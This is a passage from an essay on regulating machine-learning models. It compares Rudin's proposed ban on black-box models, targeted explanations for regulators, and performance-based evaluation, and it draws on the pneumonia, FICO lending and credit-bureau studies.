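To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to determine which decisions are high-stakes, which models are interpretable, how to measure performance and how close two results must be to count as the same. In the invented lending example, the model with 400 boosted trees had an AUC of 0.80 and the scorecard 0.78. The bank would have to switch to the scorecard unless the regulator considered that a real difference.

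Somebody also has to build the competing model. Rudin puts the burden on the seller and says selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. But a seller has little reason to search hard for a model that would make its product illegal. The regulator would probably have to build one itself or give outsiders enough data to try.

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a later statement to the US Senate, Rudin words the ban more strictly. She would forbid black boxes in decisions that deeply affect someone's life unless nobody can construct an equally accurate interpretable model. Under the 2019 wording, a critic could stop a black box by producing an interpretable model that did as well, whereas the Senate wording apparently requires the seller to show that no such model is possible. A certificate like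 the one from CORELS could establish this for rule lists, but the seller would need something similar for scorecards, trees and every other interpretable form. Rudin would apply the rule at least to bail, parole, home loans and many medical decisions. She allows exceptions for models that are 100 percent accurate and for results that people can easily check.

A regulator would have much less to do under the reporting rule, because it would not have to decide whether 0.78 is as good as 0.80. The bank would publish both figures, and anyone could ask whether the difference justified using a model nobody can read. The regulator would mainly check that the bank had built its scorecard carefully. Rudin complains that machine-learning researchers put more effort into tuning their own methods than the ones they compare them with, and a bank defending a black box would be tempted to do the same. She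 hopes that the risk of public criticism would keep organisations honest.

Either requirement could cost companies money, since it is hard to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing their models to the public. She admits that a ban applied too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

### The pneumonia model

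Some medical researchers faced this choice in the mid-1990s, in a large project funded by Cost-Effective HealthCare. They wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use them.

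The reason was the asthma pattern in Lipton's example, which a different program in the same project had found. Asthmatics with pneumonia had usually gone straight to intensive care, which had been saving them, so a hospital that relied on the pattern would have sent such patients home.

The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as leaving asthmatics out of the training data, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, leading the networks to rate them as low-risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression despite its lower AUC. It also gave asthma a negative weight, but they could see and change that weight.

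In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets with a more flexible model that people could still read. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 percent died, with 46 inputs for each. The model is additive, which means that it works out a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

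The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of death, and β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how the risk changes with one input, and unlike in logistic regression, it can have any shape. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs whose effects depend on each other, and a doctor can view it as a coloured map. This model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs. The age curve stays at about −0.25 up to age 50 and reaches about +0.35 at 85. If we ignore the pairs that involve age, an 85-year-old has log-odds 0.6 higher than a 50-year-old who is otherwise the same, which multiplies the odds of death by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

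| Model | AUC, pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the additive model recovered most of the gain that the earlier researchers had given up.

The asthma term lowered the risk in this model too. Caruana and colleagues say a doctor can repair the model by deleting the term, so that asthma makes no difference, or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a term doesn't bias the other predictions, because the model's designers set every term to average zero across the training patients. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as with asthma, and the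 original project had missed both patterns.

The heart-rate graph revealed a different kind of problem. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data had no patients in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as 0. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes a similar benefit in a project that used records going back to the 1880s to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. No complex method beat logistic regression, and power engineers who looked at the regression models could point out problems in the data, which led to better predictions.

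### Where understanding and selection meet

In the pneumonia case, the hospital could not choose a model safely without understanding it. However accurate the model was, doctors had to read it to find out what it relied on before deciding whether to use, change or reject it. Caruana (2017) said in a talk that even if a model were trained on a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95, an expert must be able to understand and edit it before anyone uses it on patients.

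This is stricter than Rudin's ban, which applies only when a readable model performs equally well. The neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and the readable model 0.77, so under the ban the hospital could have used the network unless somebody found a readable model that performed as well.

A regulator could also be misled by test data about which model performs better. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so asthmatics did well in both, and a model that rated them as safe looked accurate. Correcting the asthma term would probably make the additive model's AUC slightly worse, so a regulator who compared the corrected model with an uncorrected black box might conclude that the black box was more accurate and allow it. The regulator would need to know how well each model predicts what happens to patients who are sent home, but the hospital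 records couldn't provide this for asthmatics. For the same reason, the doctor who redraws the term has to rely on medical knowledge to decide how high to make it.

A post-hoc explanation might also have exposed the asthma problem. Rudin mentions a neural network for reading chest X-rays that relied partly on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated the type of machine. She says that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. The additive model's advantage is that its 56 graphs are the whole model, so a doctor who has looked at all of them knows that there is nothing else to inspect.

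### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO held a contest for explainable models with Google and several universities. It gave entrants 23 facts about each of many borrowers, roughly half of whom had failed to repay. Entrants had to predict who would default and explain both the model and its individual predictions. Rudin later wrote that the organisers had told entrants to create a black box and then explain it. The Duke team, which submitted an interpretable model anyway, wrote more mildly in its 2018 paper that the guidelines didn't necessarily ask for one.

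Their model sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group produces its own probability of default, and a weighted sum of the ten gives the final probability. Within a group, the model awards points for each condition that the borrower meets. For an input called the external risk estimate, which combines several other signs of risk and is higher for safer borrowers, the points are:

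| Condition | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | +0.782 |
| Below 71 | +0.748 |
| Below 76 | +0.595 |
| Below 81 | +0.768 |
| Any recorded value | −1.094 |

A borrower at 73 meets the last three conditions and gets 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 0.269 points. A borrower at 60 meets all five and gets 1.799. The team did not allow negative points for the first four conditions, so a worse estimate can never make a borrower look safer. FICO had asked for this property for several inputs. Without it, an applicant might be told that a longer credit history had counted against her.

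The model's AUC averaged 0.806 over ten test samples, against 0.800 for both the best boosted trees and the best neural network. These differences are too small to matter, but they show that the readable model performed no worse than the others. The other methods' results depended heavily on how the team prepared the data. When the team trained them on the original inputs instead of inputs cut into ranges, boosted trees reached only 0.782 and neural networks 0.764.

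FICO announced winners from IBM, Duke and New York University, and the Duke entry received the FICO Recognition Prize. The winning team scored highest on a test of how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction, and how long they took to go through. This is a reasonable test of understanding, but it doesn't show whether the lender needed a black box. The Duke team doubted that lenders would welcome the answer to that question. They thought their entry might have served FICO's customers better than it served FICO, which could prefer to keep its model secret.

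They also supplied short summaries with their readable model. According to one, the model predicted a high risk for all 700 people in the data with an external risk estimate of 63 or less and a revolving-credit burden of at least 73. A borrower who meets both conditions can be sure that nobody in the data who met them got a better result. But the need for summaries suggests that a model with ten groups and 23 inputs is not easy for most borrowers to understand.

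### How simple is simple enough?

Räz (2024) argues in *ML interpretability* that even the standard examples of simple models are not automatically interpretable. A decision tree that keeps growing can fit any finite set of records perfectly, however complicated the pattern, but by then nobody can understand it. So a rule that permits "decision trees" permits almost anything. Only small trees are interpretable, and there is no natural cutoff for what counts as small.

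He also finds that people understand different simple models in different ways. In a linear model, raising an input by one unit has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves for one applicant knows how it behaves for all of them. In a tree, learning about one branch reveals nothing about the others, so a person has to start with how the tree divides the applicants and then look at the prediction for each group. The only models that are both linear and trees give everybody the same prediction.

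Räz lists four things that affect how well people can grasp a model: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the effect of each input can be, and how far the inputs interact. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. A five-leaf tree may combine four inputs in a single path but is easy to follow, while an additive model without pairwise terms has no interactions but may contain dozens of irregular curves. Räz concludes that there is probably no single scale for ranking models, and therefore no obvious place to set a general threshold. This is a problem for Rudin's ban, which has to classify each model as either interpretable or not.

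Rudin has a fairly good reply. She never claimed that large trees are readable, and she includes λ in her formula because size matters. She also says that interpretability depends on the field and has no all-purpose definition. A regulator could set a separate limit for each type of model, such as eight leaves for a tree or ten inputs for a scorecard, without comparing the two. Räz leaves room for this, since he thinks we can say clearly what makes a particular kind of model interpretable. He compares this to mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof but mathematicians can still tell whether a given proof works. If accuracy is equal, he too would prefer a model that people can grasp as a whole to local explanations of a black box.

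The limits would still be partly arbitrary without the kind of experiments on readers that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Size can quickly become a problem in additive models. Caruana and colleagues also trained one to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms and was about as accurate as boosted trees. They call it intelligible, but they presented only the six most important terms for each of three patients. That may be enough for a doctor treating one of those patients, but it would not assure a hospital that the other terms contained no asthma problem.

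Rudin describes a lending model with the same weakness. It refuses anyone who meets any of several hundred conditions, such as having a recent late payment together with a high share of accounts paid late. The bank only has to show a refused applicant one condition she meets, and that reason is short, complete and exactly true. A regulator would have to read every condition. The model therefore serves the aim of understanding very well for applicants, but is much harder to approve under the aim of selection.

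### Rudin's position since 2025

Rudin's 2025 paper defends the ban's main assumption for a more clearly defined set of problems. She distinguishes noisy problems, in which identical inputs can lead to different outcomes, from problems in which they can't. Predicting how borrowers will behave is noisy, because two borrowers with the same records may act differently, while recognizing a chair in a picture is not. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks. But she says small models do about as well as black boxes on most noisy problems with data in tables, because noise leaves many models almost equally accurate and some of them are likely to be simple.

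She also defines "simple" broadly, as roughly anything that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and carefully optimised trees. She thinks plain linear models are often too crude. The risk of another arrest, for example, falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't represent. Allowing curves makes it easier to find a readable model that is accurate enough to trigger the ban, but curves are harder for the regulator to check than a row of points.

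Much of the evidence for these claims comes from Rudin's own group, which has recently done more work in hospitals. Duke University's *Cynthia D. Rudin* page lists 2025 papers on mortality scores for critical-care patients and on testing an interpretable model of breast masses at several sites. It also lists one called *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. In 2019 Rudin counted any proprietary model as a black box, so a company that kept its model secret could not have satisfied her ban. If secret models can now qualify as interpretable, a regulator would need the right to inspect them, since nobody else outside the company could confirm that they are interpretable.

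## The case for permitting complex models that pass a targeted explanation

Under Rudin's ban, a regulator may have to reject a model because nobody can read it. Blattner and colleagues, who are economists, think this is often a mistake. A regulator usually has a particular worry about a lender, such as unequal treatment of ethnic groups or too much risky lending before a recession. She could let the lender use a complex model if a short summary of it, chosen to expose that problem, looks acceptable. This summary, called a targeted explanation, is a post-hoc explanation used to select models, so it doesn't have to be informative to a refused applicant.

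### A regulator and a lender with different goals

Blattner and colleagues treat regulation as a game between two players. The regulator sets limits, and then the lender chooses a model f that turns an applicant's record x into an estimated probability of repayment. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if she defaults. The lender wants accurate predictions, so it tries to minimise the mean squared error:

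E[(y − f(x))²]

If the model gives a borrower a 0.9 chance of repaying, the squared error is 0.01 if she repays and 0.81 if she defaults.

The regulator also wants something else, so her ideal model f_R differs from the lender's ideal model f_L. Her loss from any model is its average squared distance from her ideal. She can't examine the lender's model directly, because it is too complicated or the lender keeps it secret. She sees only a linear summary, the weighted sum of a few chosen inputs, x_S, that comes closest to the model's predictions. She announces the weights she will accept, and the lender can use any model whose summary has those weights.

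The paper's first result, Proposition 1, gives the lender's best response:

f(x) = x_S·β_R + [f_L(x) − x_S·β_L]

Here β_R stands for the weights the regulator demands and β_L for the weights that would summarise the lender's ideal model. The first term is the part of the model the regulator sees, where the lender uses the weights she demands. The part in brackets is the remainder, where the lender does what it would have done without regulation. Because the remainder is uncorrelated with the summarised inputs, the lender's squared error splits into two sums, and the regulator's demands affect only one of them.

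### An example with past defaults and home-equity loans

Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no inputs: whether the applicant has defaulted before, and whether she has a home-equity line of credit, which lets a homeowner borrow against the value of the house. People with a home-equity line are more likely than others to repay in a good economy but less likely in a bad one. The lender cares about both situations, and the regulator only about the bad economy.

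The numbers in this example are invented because the paper gives none. Half of applicants have a past default and a fifth have a credit line, and neither makes the other more likely. On average, 80 percent of applicants repay in a good economy and 60 percent in a bad one. A past default lowers the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points in either economy. A credit line raises it by 10 points in a good economy and lowers it by 15 in a bad one. The lender gives the good economy a weight of 80 percent, so it adds 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 points for a credit line.

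| Predicted repayment (%) | Neither | Credit line only | Past default only | Both | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's ideal model | 85 | 90 | 65 | 70 | 320 |
| Regulator's ideal model | 73 | 58 | 53 | 38 | 0 |
| Complex model, summary covers past default | 69 | 74 | 49 | 54 | 64 |
| Complex model, summary covers credit line | 73 | 58 | 53 | 38 | 0 |
| Simple model using only past default | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 36 |

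If the summary covers past default, the regulator can set the average prediction at 60 percent and the effect of a past default at −20 points. The lender complies but still adds 5 points for a credit line. An applicant with a credit line and no past default gets a prediction of 74 percent, although the regulator wants 58.

If the summary covers the credit line instead, the regulator can set the credit line's effect at −15 points. The lender can still treat past defaults as it likes, but it agrees with the regulator about those, so she gets exactly the model she wants.

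The last row shows a ban on complex models, under which the regulator allows one input and sets its weight. The resulting model does not use credit lines. The regulator would rather leave them out than count them in the applicant's favour, so for her the ban is better than a complex model with the wrong summary but worse than one with the right summary.

In the paper's version, the effect of a credit line can also depend on whether the applicant has defaulted before, which a one-input model can't represent. With these numbers, allowing the complex model with the wrong summary would be better than the ban only if the effect differed by more than 26 points between applicants who have defaulted and those who haven't.

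### When a ban on complex models is better

The general condition compares two leftovers. The regulator does better by permitting complex models if

min_β E[(f_L(x) − f_R(x) − x_S·β)²] < min_β E[(f_R(x) − x_T·β)²]

where x_S are the inputs in the summary and x_T are the inputs a simple model may use. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary can't capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal that a simple model can't capture. A ban is therefore best when the regulator's ideal model is easier to describe simply than the difference between the two ideals.

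This follows from Proposition 1. By choosing the weights, the regulator adds a linear correction to the lender's ideal model, and the left side is her loss after the best correction. Under a ban, she dictates the whole model, and the right side is her loss from whatever the best simple model leaves out. In the example, the right side is 36, while the left side is 64 if the summary covers past default and 0 if it covers the credit line. If the regulator had thought that credit lines should make no difference, a model using only past default would have matched her ideal exactly, and her loss under a ban would have been zero.

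The condition has changed since the paper first appeared. In Blattner and colleagues' July 2021 version, a ban was inefficient if the bias from the two sides' disagreement was small relative to the uncertainty about the true state of the world. In the latest revision, from May 2024, the main results assume that the regulator knows how borrowers behave, and the condition depends on how hard the disagreement is to describe.

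A ban can also create a disagreement between a model's developer and its user. Suppose a hospital buys a screening tool from a company that trained it on different patients. If patients with the same records face the same risk in both places, a flexible model that is right about every kind of patient suits both the company and the hospital. But if a rule forces the company to leave out heart conditions, the weight on high blood pressure will partly stand in for them, by an amount that depends on how often the two occur together among the company's patients. That weight may be wrong for the hospital. Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that this argument doesn't account for limited data. It also doesn't apply to the pneumonia model, because an asthmatic sent home faces a different risk from an asthmatic with the same record in intensive care.

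### Why the regulator shouldn't ask for an average picture

Most explanation methods are designed to preserve as much of a model's overall behaviour as possible. In the home-equity example, past default accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the lender's predictions, so such a method, if limited to one input, would show past default, even though the two sides agree about it. Blattner and colleagues show that the best summary uses the inputs that best predict the difference between the two ideal models, f_L − f_R.

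A summary that covered only credit lines would be little help to a programmer trying to understand the lender's model, but it would give the regulator exactly what it needs.

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025), a follow-up by two of the same economists, gives an even simpler illustration. A lender can use a risky rule, a conservative rule or an imprecise one, and the regulator can only sort the rules into two groups. If she sorts them by overall similarity, the risky and conservative rules may end up together, and then she can't stop the lender from using the risky one. If she sorts them only by whether they are risky, she has enough information to stop the lender.

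The same reasoning applies to disparate impact, which is a difference in outcomes between protected groups produced by a rule that doesn't mention the groups. Suppose the regulator values accuracy but subtracts a penalty of λ times the gap between the majority's average score and the minority's. Her ideal model is then

f_R(x) = f_L(x) − λ/(2p(1 − p)) × (g(x) − p)

where p is the majority's share of all applicants and g(x) is its share among applicants with record x. People whose records are more typical of the minority get higher scores than the lender would give them, and people whose records are more typical of the majority get lower ones. Since the two ideals differ only through g(x), the best summary uses the inputs that best predict which group someone belongs to, even if they say little about default. If the regulator can observe group membership itself, she needs only the average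 score of each group.

### The lending study

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80 percent of the files, using 518 inputs to predict default within two years, and tested the results on the rest. They inferred from names and addresses whether each borrower belonged to an ethnic or racial minority, but the credit score didn't use this. The summaries covered five inputs, and the simple models were linear regressions on five inputs. They counted an applicant as approved if her predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent.

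| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no regulation | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model, lender sets the weights | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator sets the weights | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

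For scale, predicting the average repayment rate for everybody would give an error of about 0.130.

Without regulation, the lender approved majority applicants about 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. A general summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and a targeted one to almost zero. Both regulated models also predicted repayment better than the simple models did.

According to the paper's introduction, the simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but in the results the gap fell by about 2.8 points, to 1.8, when the lender set the weights and by about 3.5 points, to 1.0, when the regulator did. The simple model still did worse than the boosted trees with a targeted summary, but it removed most of the gap.

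The regulator's advantage also depends on what the lender does with the scores. Under the targeted summary, the average scores of the two groups were still 4 points apart, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. A lender that used the scores to set interest rates could therefore charge minority borrowers more on average. The approval gap disappeared at a cut-off of 85 percent but might remain at a different one.

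The two summaries used quite different inputs. The general one relied heavily on records of late payment, such as the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted one included the average credit limit on a person's cards and whether they had recently been paying off the balance. The lender's model linked higher credit limits to a lower risk of default, with a weight of −0.040. The regulator demanded a weight of +0.008, which nearly removes the link. Blattner and colleagues suggest that inputs like these reflect people's past access to credit, which may be why they help predict group membership.

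The simple models were a weak test of Rudin's position. Blattner and colleagues report that a linear model using all the inputs had an error of 0.0959, very close to that of the unregulated boosted trees. A commercial credit score used alone had an error of 0.1031, which was lower than the simple models' error and equal to that of the boosted trees with a targeted summary. So the simple models seem to have done badly mainly because they had so few inputs. The readable model that matched boosted trees in the FICO challenge used 23 inputs. Blattner and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they allowed ten or twenty inputs in both the simple models and the summaries. But they didn't compare the regulated boosted trees with a carefully built scorecard also designed to reduce the approval gap.

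### Predicting defaults in a bad economy

In the second test, the regulator cares only about how well the model predicts in a bad economy, while the lender gives the bad economy a weight of 20 percent. Blattner and colleagues represented the bad economy by adding 50,000 people whom card companies had recently turned down, and assumed that all of them would repay in a good economy and all would default in a bad one. The test therefore shows how the method works when two sides disagree about risk, but it isn't evidence about how borrowers behave in real recessions.

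| Model | Error, good economy | Error, bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no regulation | 0.0932 | 0.1778 |
| Boosted trees, general summary | 0.1231 | 0.1564 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.1246 | 0.1555 |
| Simple model, lender sets the weights | 0.1044 | 0.1959 |
| Simple model, regulator sets the weights | 0.1333 | 0.1752 |

For the regulator, the boosted trees with either summary clearly did better than the simple models. The choice of summary hardly mattered this time, because the inputs that identify the rejected applicants are similar to those that predict default in general. The effect on lending decisions was also fairly small. In the bad economy, the unregulated model approved 64.8 percent of the people who went on to default, compared with 63.5 percent for the model with a targeted summary and about 67.7 percent for the simple models.

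Blattner and colleagues say that the lender also prefers the regulated complex models to any simple one. The figures in the table don't support this. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, the lender's combined error is 0.131 under the targeted summary and 0.123 with its own simple model, so it would prefer a ban on complex models if it could still choose the simple model's weights. It prefers the complex model only if the regulator would otherwise dictate those weights, which would raise its combined error to 0.142. A regulator who demanded less might find a complex model that both sides liked better, but she would be compromising on her own goal.

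### What the regulator has to know already

A targeted explanation works only if the regulator knows what she is worried about. A summary covering asthma would have exposed the known problem with the pneumonia model, but no targeted explanation could have reassured the researchers about patterns that nobody had thought of.

A regulator who doesn't know what to look for could ask for a general summary instead. In the fairness test, the general summary removed most of the approval gap, but in the home-equity example it did worse than a ban. I think the strongest argument for keeping Rudin's approach available is that a person who can read the whole model may notice a problem she wasn't looking for.

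The summaries are also linear, so they can miss effects that go up and then down. Suppose the regulator demands that the average credit limit have no effect on scores. If a model gives low scores to people with very low or very high limits, the limit may still have a weight of zero in the summary. The regulator would see no effect, even though people were being refused because their limits were low. She could catch this by adding a yes-or-no input for very low limits, but she would have to suspect the problem first.

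The most demanding assumption, in the version of the game that Blattner and colleagues solve, is that the regulator knows as much about borrowers as the lender does. In the lending study, they found the weights she should demand by training her ideal model with boosted trees on the same data the lender had, and then summarising it. A real regulator who could do this would already have a complex model of her own. Blattner and colleagues say that a regulator with only a rough idea of the data can choose the inputs for a summary in much the same way, by averaging over the possibilities, but she would still have to decide what weights to demand. Gillis and colleagues accept that if she can't see the training data and has little idea what they contain, checking a finished model may be less useful, and a rule limiting lenders to simple models could make more sense.

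### When to check, and who sees the result

Checking a model also takes the regulator time and money, which the original paper leaves out. Gillis and colleagues account for both in their example of the risky and conservative rules. Good and bad economies are equally likely, and the lender can sometimes tell from its training data that a bad one is coming. The regulator values the risky rule at 5 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, and the conservative rule at 2 in either. The lender always prefers the risky rule.

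With no regulation, the regulator's average payoff is (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and it is also 2 if she bans the risky rule in advance. If she checks the lender's choice against the training data before the lender uses it, she can require the conservative rule only when the data point to a bad economy. This raises her payoff to 2.75 minus the cost of the check, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.75. She can save money by investigating only when the lender has used the risky rule and the economy has turned bad. As long as the lender fears the punishment, it makes the same choices as it would under the advance check, and she expects to pay only a quarter of the cost.

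She could also punish bad results instead of inspecting the model. In this example, a heavy penalty makes the lender always use the conservative rule, which brings her payoff back to 2, though a well-chosen lighter penalty would work as well as inspection. But a bad result may be due to bad luck, whereas an inspection covers only what the lender chose.

Using a related economic model, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) conclude in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* that when private and possibly discriminatory companies build algorithms, the best regulation requires disclosure and doesn't otherwise restrict training. Blattner and colleagues deal with the harder case in which the regulator can't obtain or understand everything about the algorithm.

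In both cases the explanation is for the regulator, and applicants may never see it. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) defends this arrangement for credit scoring. Applicants have strong reasons to game a score and can work out how, and the score measures something different from their ability to repay. The invented applicant who gets her card limits doubled is an example. But withholding the model also makes it harder for applicants to learn why a lender refused them, so a lender that passes the regulator's test may still owe them a separate explanation.

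Gillis and colleagues describe another check, in which the regulator runs the model on a set of test cases. This shows how the model treats a few borrowers given all their inputs, whereas a targeted explanation covers only a few inputs but applies to all borrowers. The test may be easier to carry out, and it suits a regulator who can more easily give examples of decisions she objects to than name the inputs behind them.

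## The case for judging models by tested performance

A regulator who runs a lender's model on test cases learns how it behaves without learning how it works. Some philosophers and medical researchers think tests of this kind should decide which models people use. On this view, a model should be judged by whether it does its job where people will use it. People should compare models' results when choosing between them, and find out where a model fails once they have it. Supporters of this view think interpretability helps less with these tasks than its proponents suppose, and does harm when people accept a worse model to get it. Grote (2023) discusses the view under the name "reliabilism" in *The Allure of Simplicity*.

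### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument about medicine in 2019. He begins with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will hold because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter, such as the strength of the materials and the loads it will carry. Doctors have much less knowledge of this kind. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century without being sure why it works.

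Medical theories have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They got cancer more often than the comparison group and more of them died, so the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have a theory of why each should work.

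London concludes that where people know little about causes, evidence that something works is worth more than an explanation of how it works. He adds that doctors' own judgments are often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say exactly how she weighed them. With software, at least, researchers can easily measure and reduce the error rate. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because people can interpret it will miss more disease, and London thinks it needs evidence that patients benefit in some other way that makes up for this.

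London would regulate models much as governments regulate drugs. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and they would approve a model only for the decisions on which it had passed tests. Developers would test the model on data from several places, look for conditions under which it becomes inaccurate, compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and keep checking it afterwards. He thinks the pneumonia model accurately predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. But the researchers noticed the mismatch by reading a rule about asthma, whereas a trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk could have revealed it only by putting asthmatics in danger.

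### Naming the real goal

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether there is a single problem to solve. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a particular technical feature provides it. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists three things that someone who asks for an understandable system might want to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or its justification. A full account of the inner workings may not provide a justification. Krishnan compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired.

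She thinks people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Those who talk about a black box problem are therefore "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself". She thinks they should name the goal and then consider every way of reaching it.

In the invented lending example, suppose the regulator worries that the model with 400 boosted trees marks down people from certain neighbourhoods. She could have the bank run it on the records of past borrowers who repaid, and calculate the percentage it would have refused in each neighbourhood. If it would have refused 10 percent in one neighbourhood and 30 percent in another, she would have found a problem without reading the trees. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The right to Explanation*, also recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes,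 because the explanations people hope for are difficult or impossible to extract from the systems.

This approach has the same weakness as a targeted explanation, since the regulator has to know what to measure. It also works only for goals that don't themselves involve an explanation. A regulator can check for discrimination by counting refusals, but an applicant can't learn from those counts why the bank refused her. Krishnan allows for such cases, and says her paper doesn't settle whether people should give up the concept.

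### Explanations that reassure without informing

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health, worries that explanations make people trust a model more without giving them better reasons to. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, she said people over-trust machines when they think the machine can do something they can't, and when they expect it to reduce a risk. Both situations are common in emergency and intensive care. She would rather tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its developers trained it on a different kind of patient.

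*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 argument by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam that explanations can help people examine a model's behaviour across many cases, but can't establish whether a doctor should believe one prediction. If a saliency map (or heat map) highlights the kidney on a scan, the doctor may assume that the model recognised the kidney, as she did, but the map can't confirm this. She fills the gap with her own medical knowledge, which makes the prediction look better supported than it is. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) similarly warns that an explanation can be persuasive and still provide little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

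Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly affects images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. If a model uses health records, and an explanation picks out a patient's body mass index and glucose, the doctor can judge whether those are sensible reasons. This is a good point about records, and it supports the understanding aim for at least some doctors. Ghassemi wants auditors to use explanations to look for bias, but she objects to giving explanations to a doctor who has one patient and no way to check whether they are right.

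Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, say that explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding". They want regulators to require clinical trials instead of explanations for riskier devices. Doctors already prescribe approved drugs without knowing the details of the trials, because they trust the people who reviewed them. Requiring every model to have an explanation that closely matches its behavior would also restrict developers to models that are easy to approximate, which could reduce accuracy in fields such as image recognition and genetics.

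Two members of that team, Babic and Cohen, later made a broader legal argument in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). They say people want explanations to guide their actions, to give the actual reasons for a decision, and to support judgments such as blame. They argue that post-hoc explanations often do none of these.

Explanations are poor guides to action partly because several different ones can fit the same decision. To use LIME, someone has to choose how close the altered copies must be to the original, how to measure the explanation's errors and how simple it should be, and mathematics doesn't settle these choices. Babic and Cohen imagine a law school that uses a model to admit students based on their college grades and entrance exam scores. To use invented numbers, suppose that slightly better grades would raise a rejected applicant's rating by 2 points, with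 no gain from improving them further, while raising the exam score would add nothing until it rose by five marks, when it would add 20 points. An explanation based on very similar applicants would identify grades as what mattered, and one based on a wider range would identify the exam. Both are fair descriptions of the applicants they cover, but someone who saw only the first would work on their grades, even though a better exam score could raise their rating much more.

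Blame depends on the real reasons for a decision. If an admissions officer rejects an applicant, it matters whether the reason was her exam score or his dislike of her accent. A post-hoc explanation of a model can give a false reason, as in Rudin's example of arrest predictions. But it is doubtful that anyone should blame a model. An applicant rejected by a model can blame the school that chose it, and the best evidence for that would probably be a record of how the school tested the model before using it.

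Babic and Cohen agree only partly with London. They think interpretable models provide real reasons, and that lawmakers should openly weigh this benefit against any loss of accuracy. In the earlier paper, Babic and colleagues would accept a black box for diagnosing irregular heartbeats if it were more accurate than a readable model. But they would want a readable model to allocate scarce dialysis machines, even if it were less accurate, because patients are competing for the machines and fairness requires the hospital to fix the rule in advance. Better test results for a black box can't answer this argument for using interpretability to select which models may be used.

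### The Swedish mammography trial

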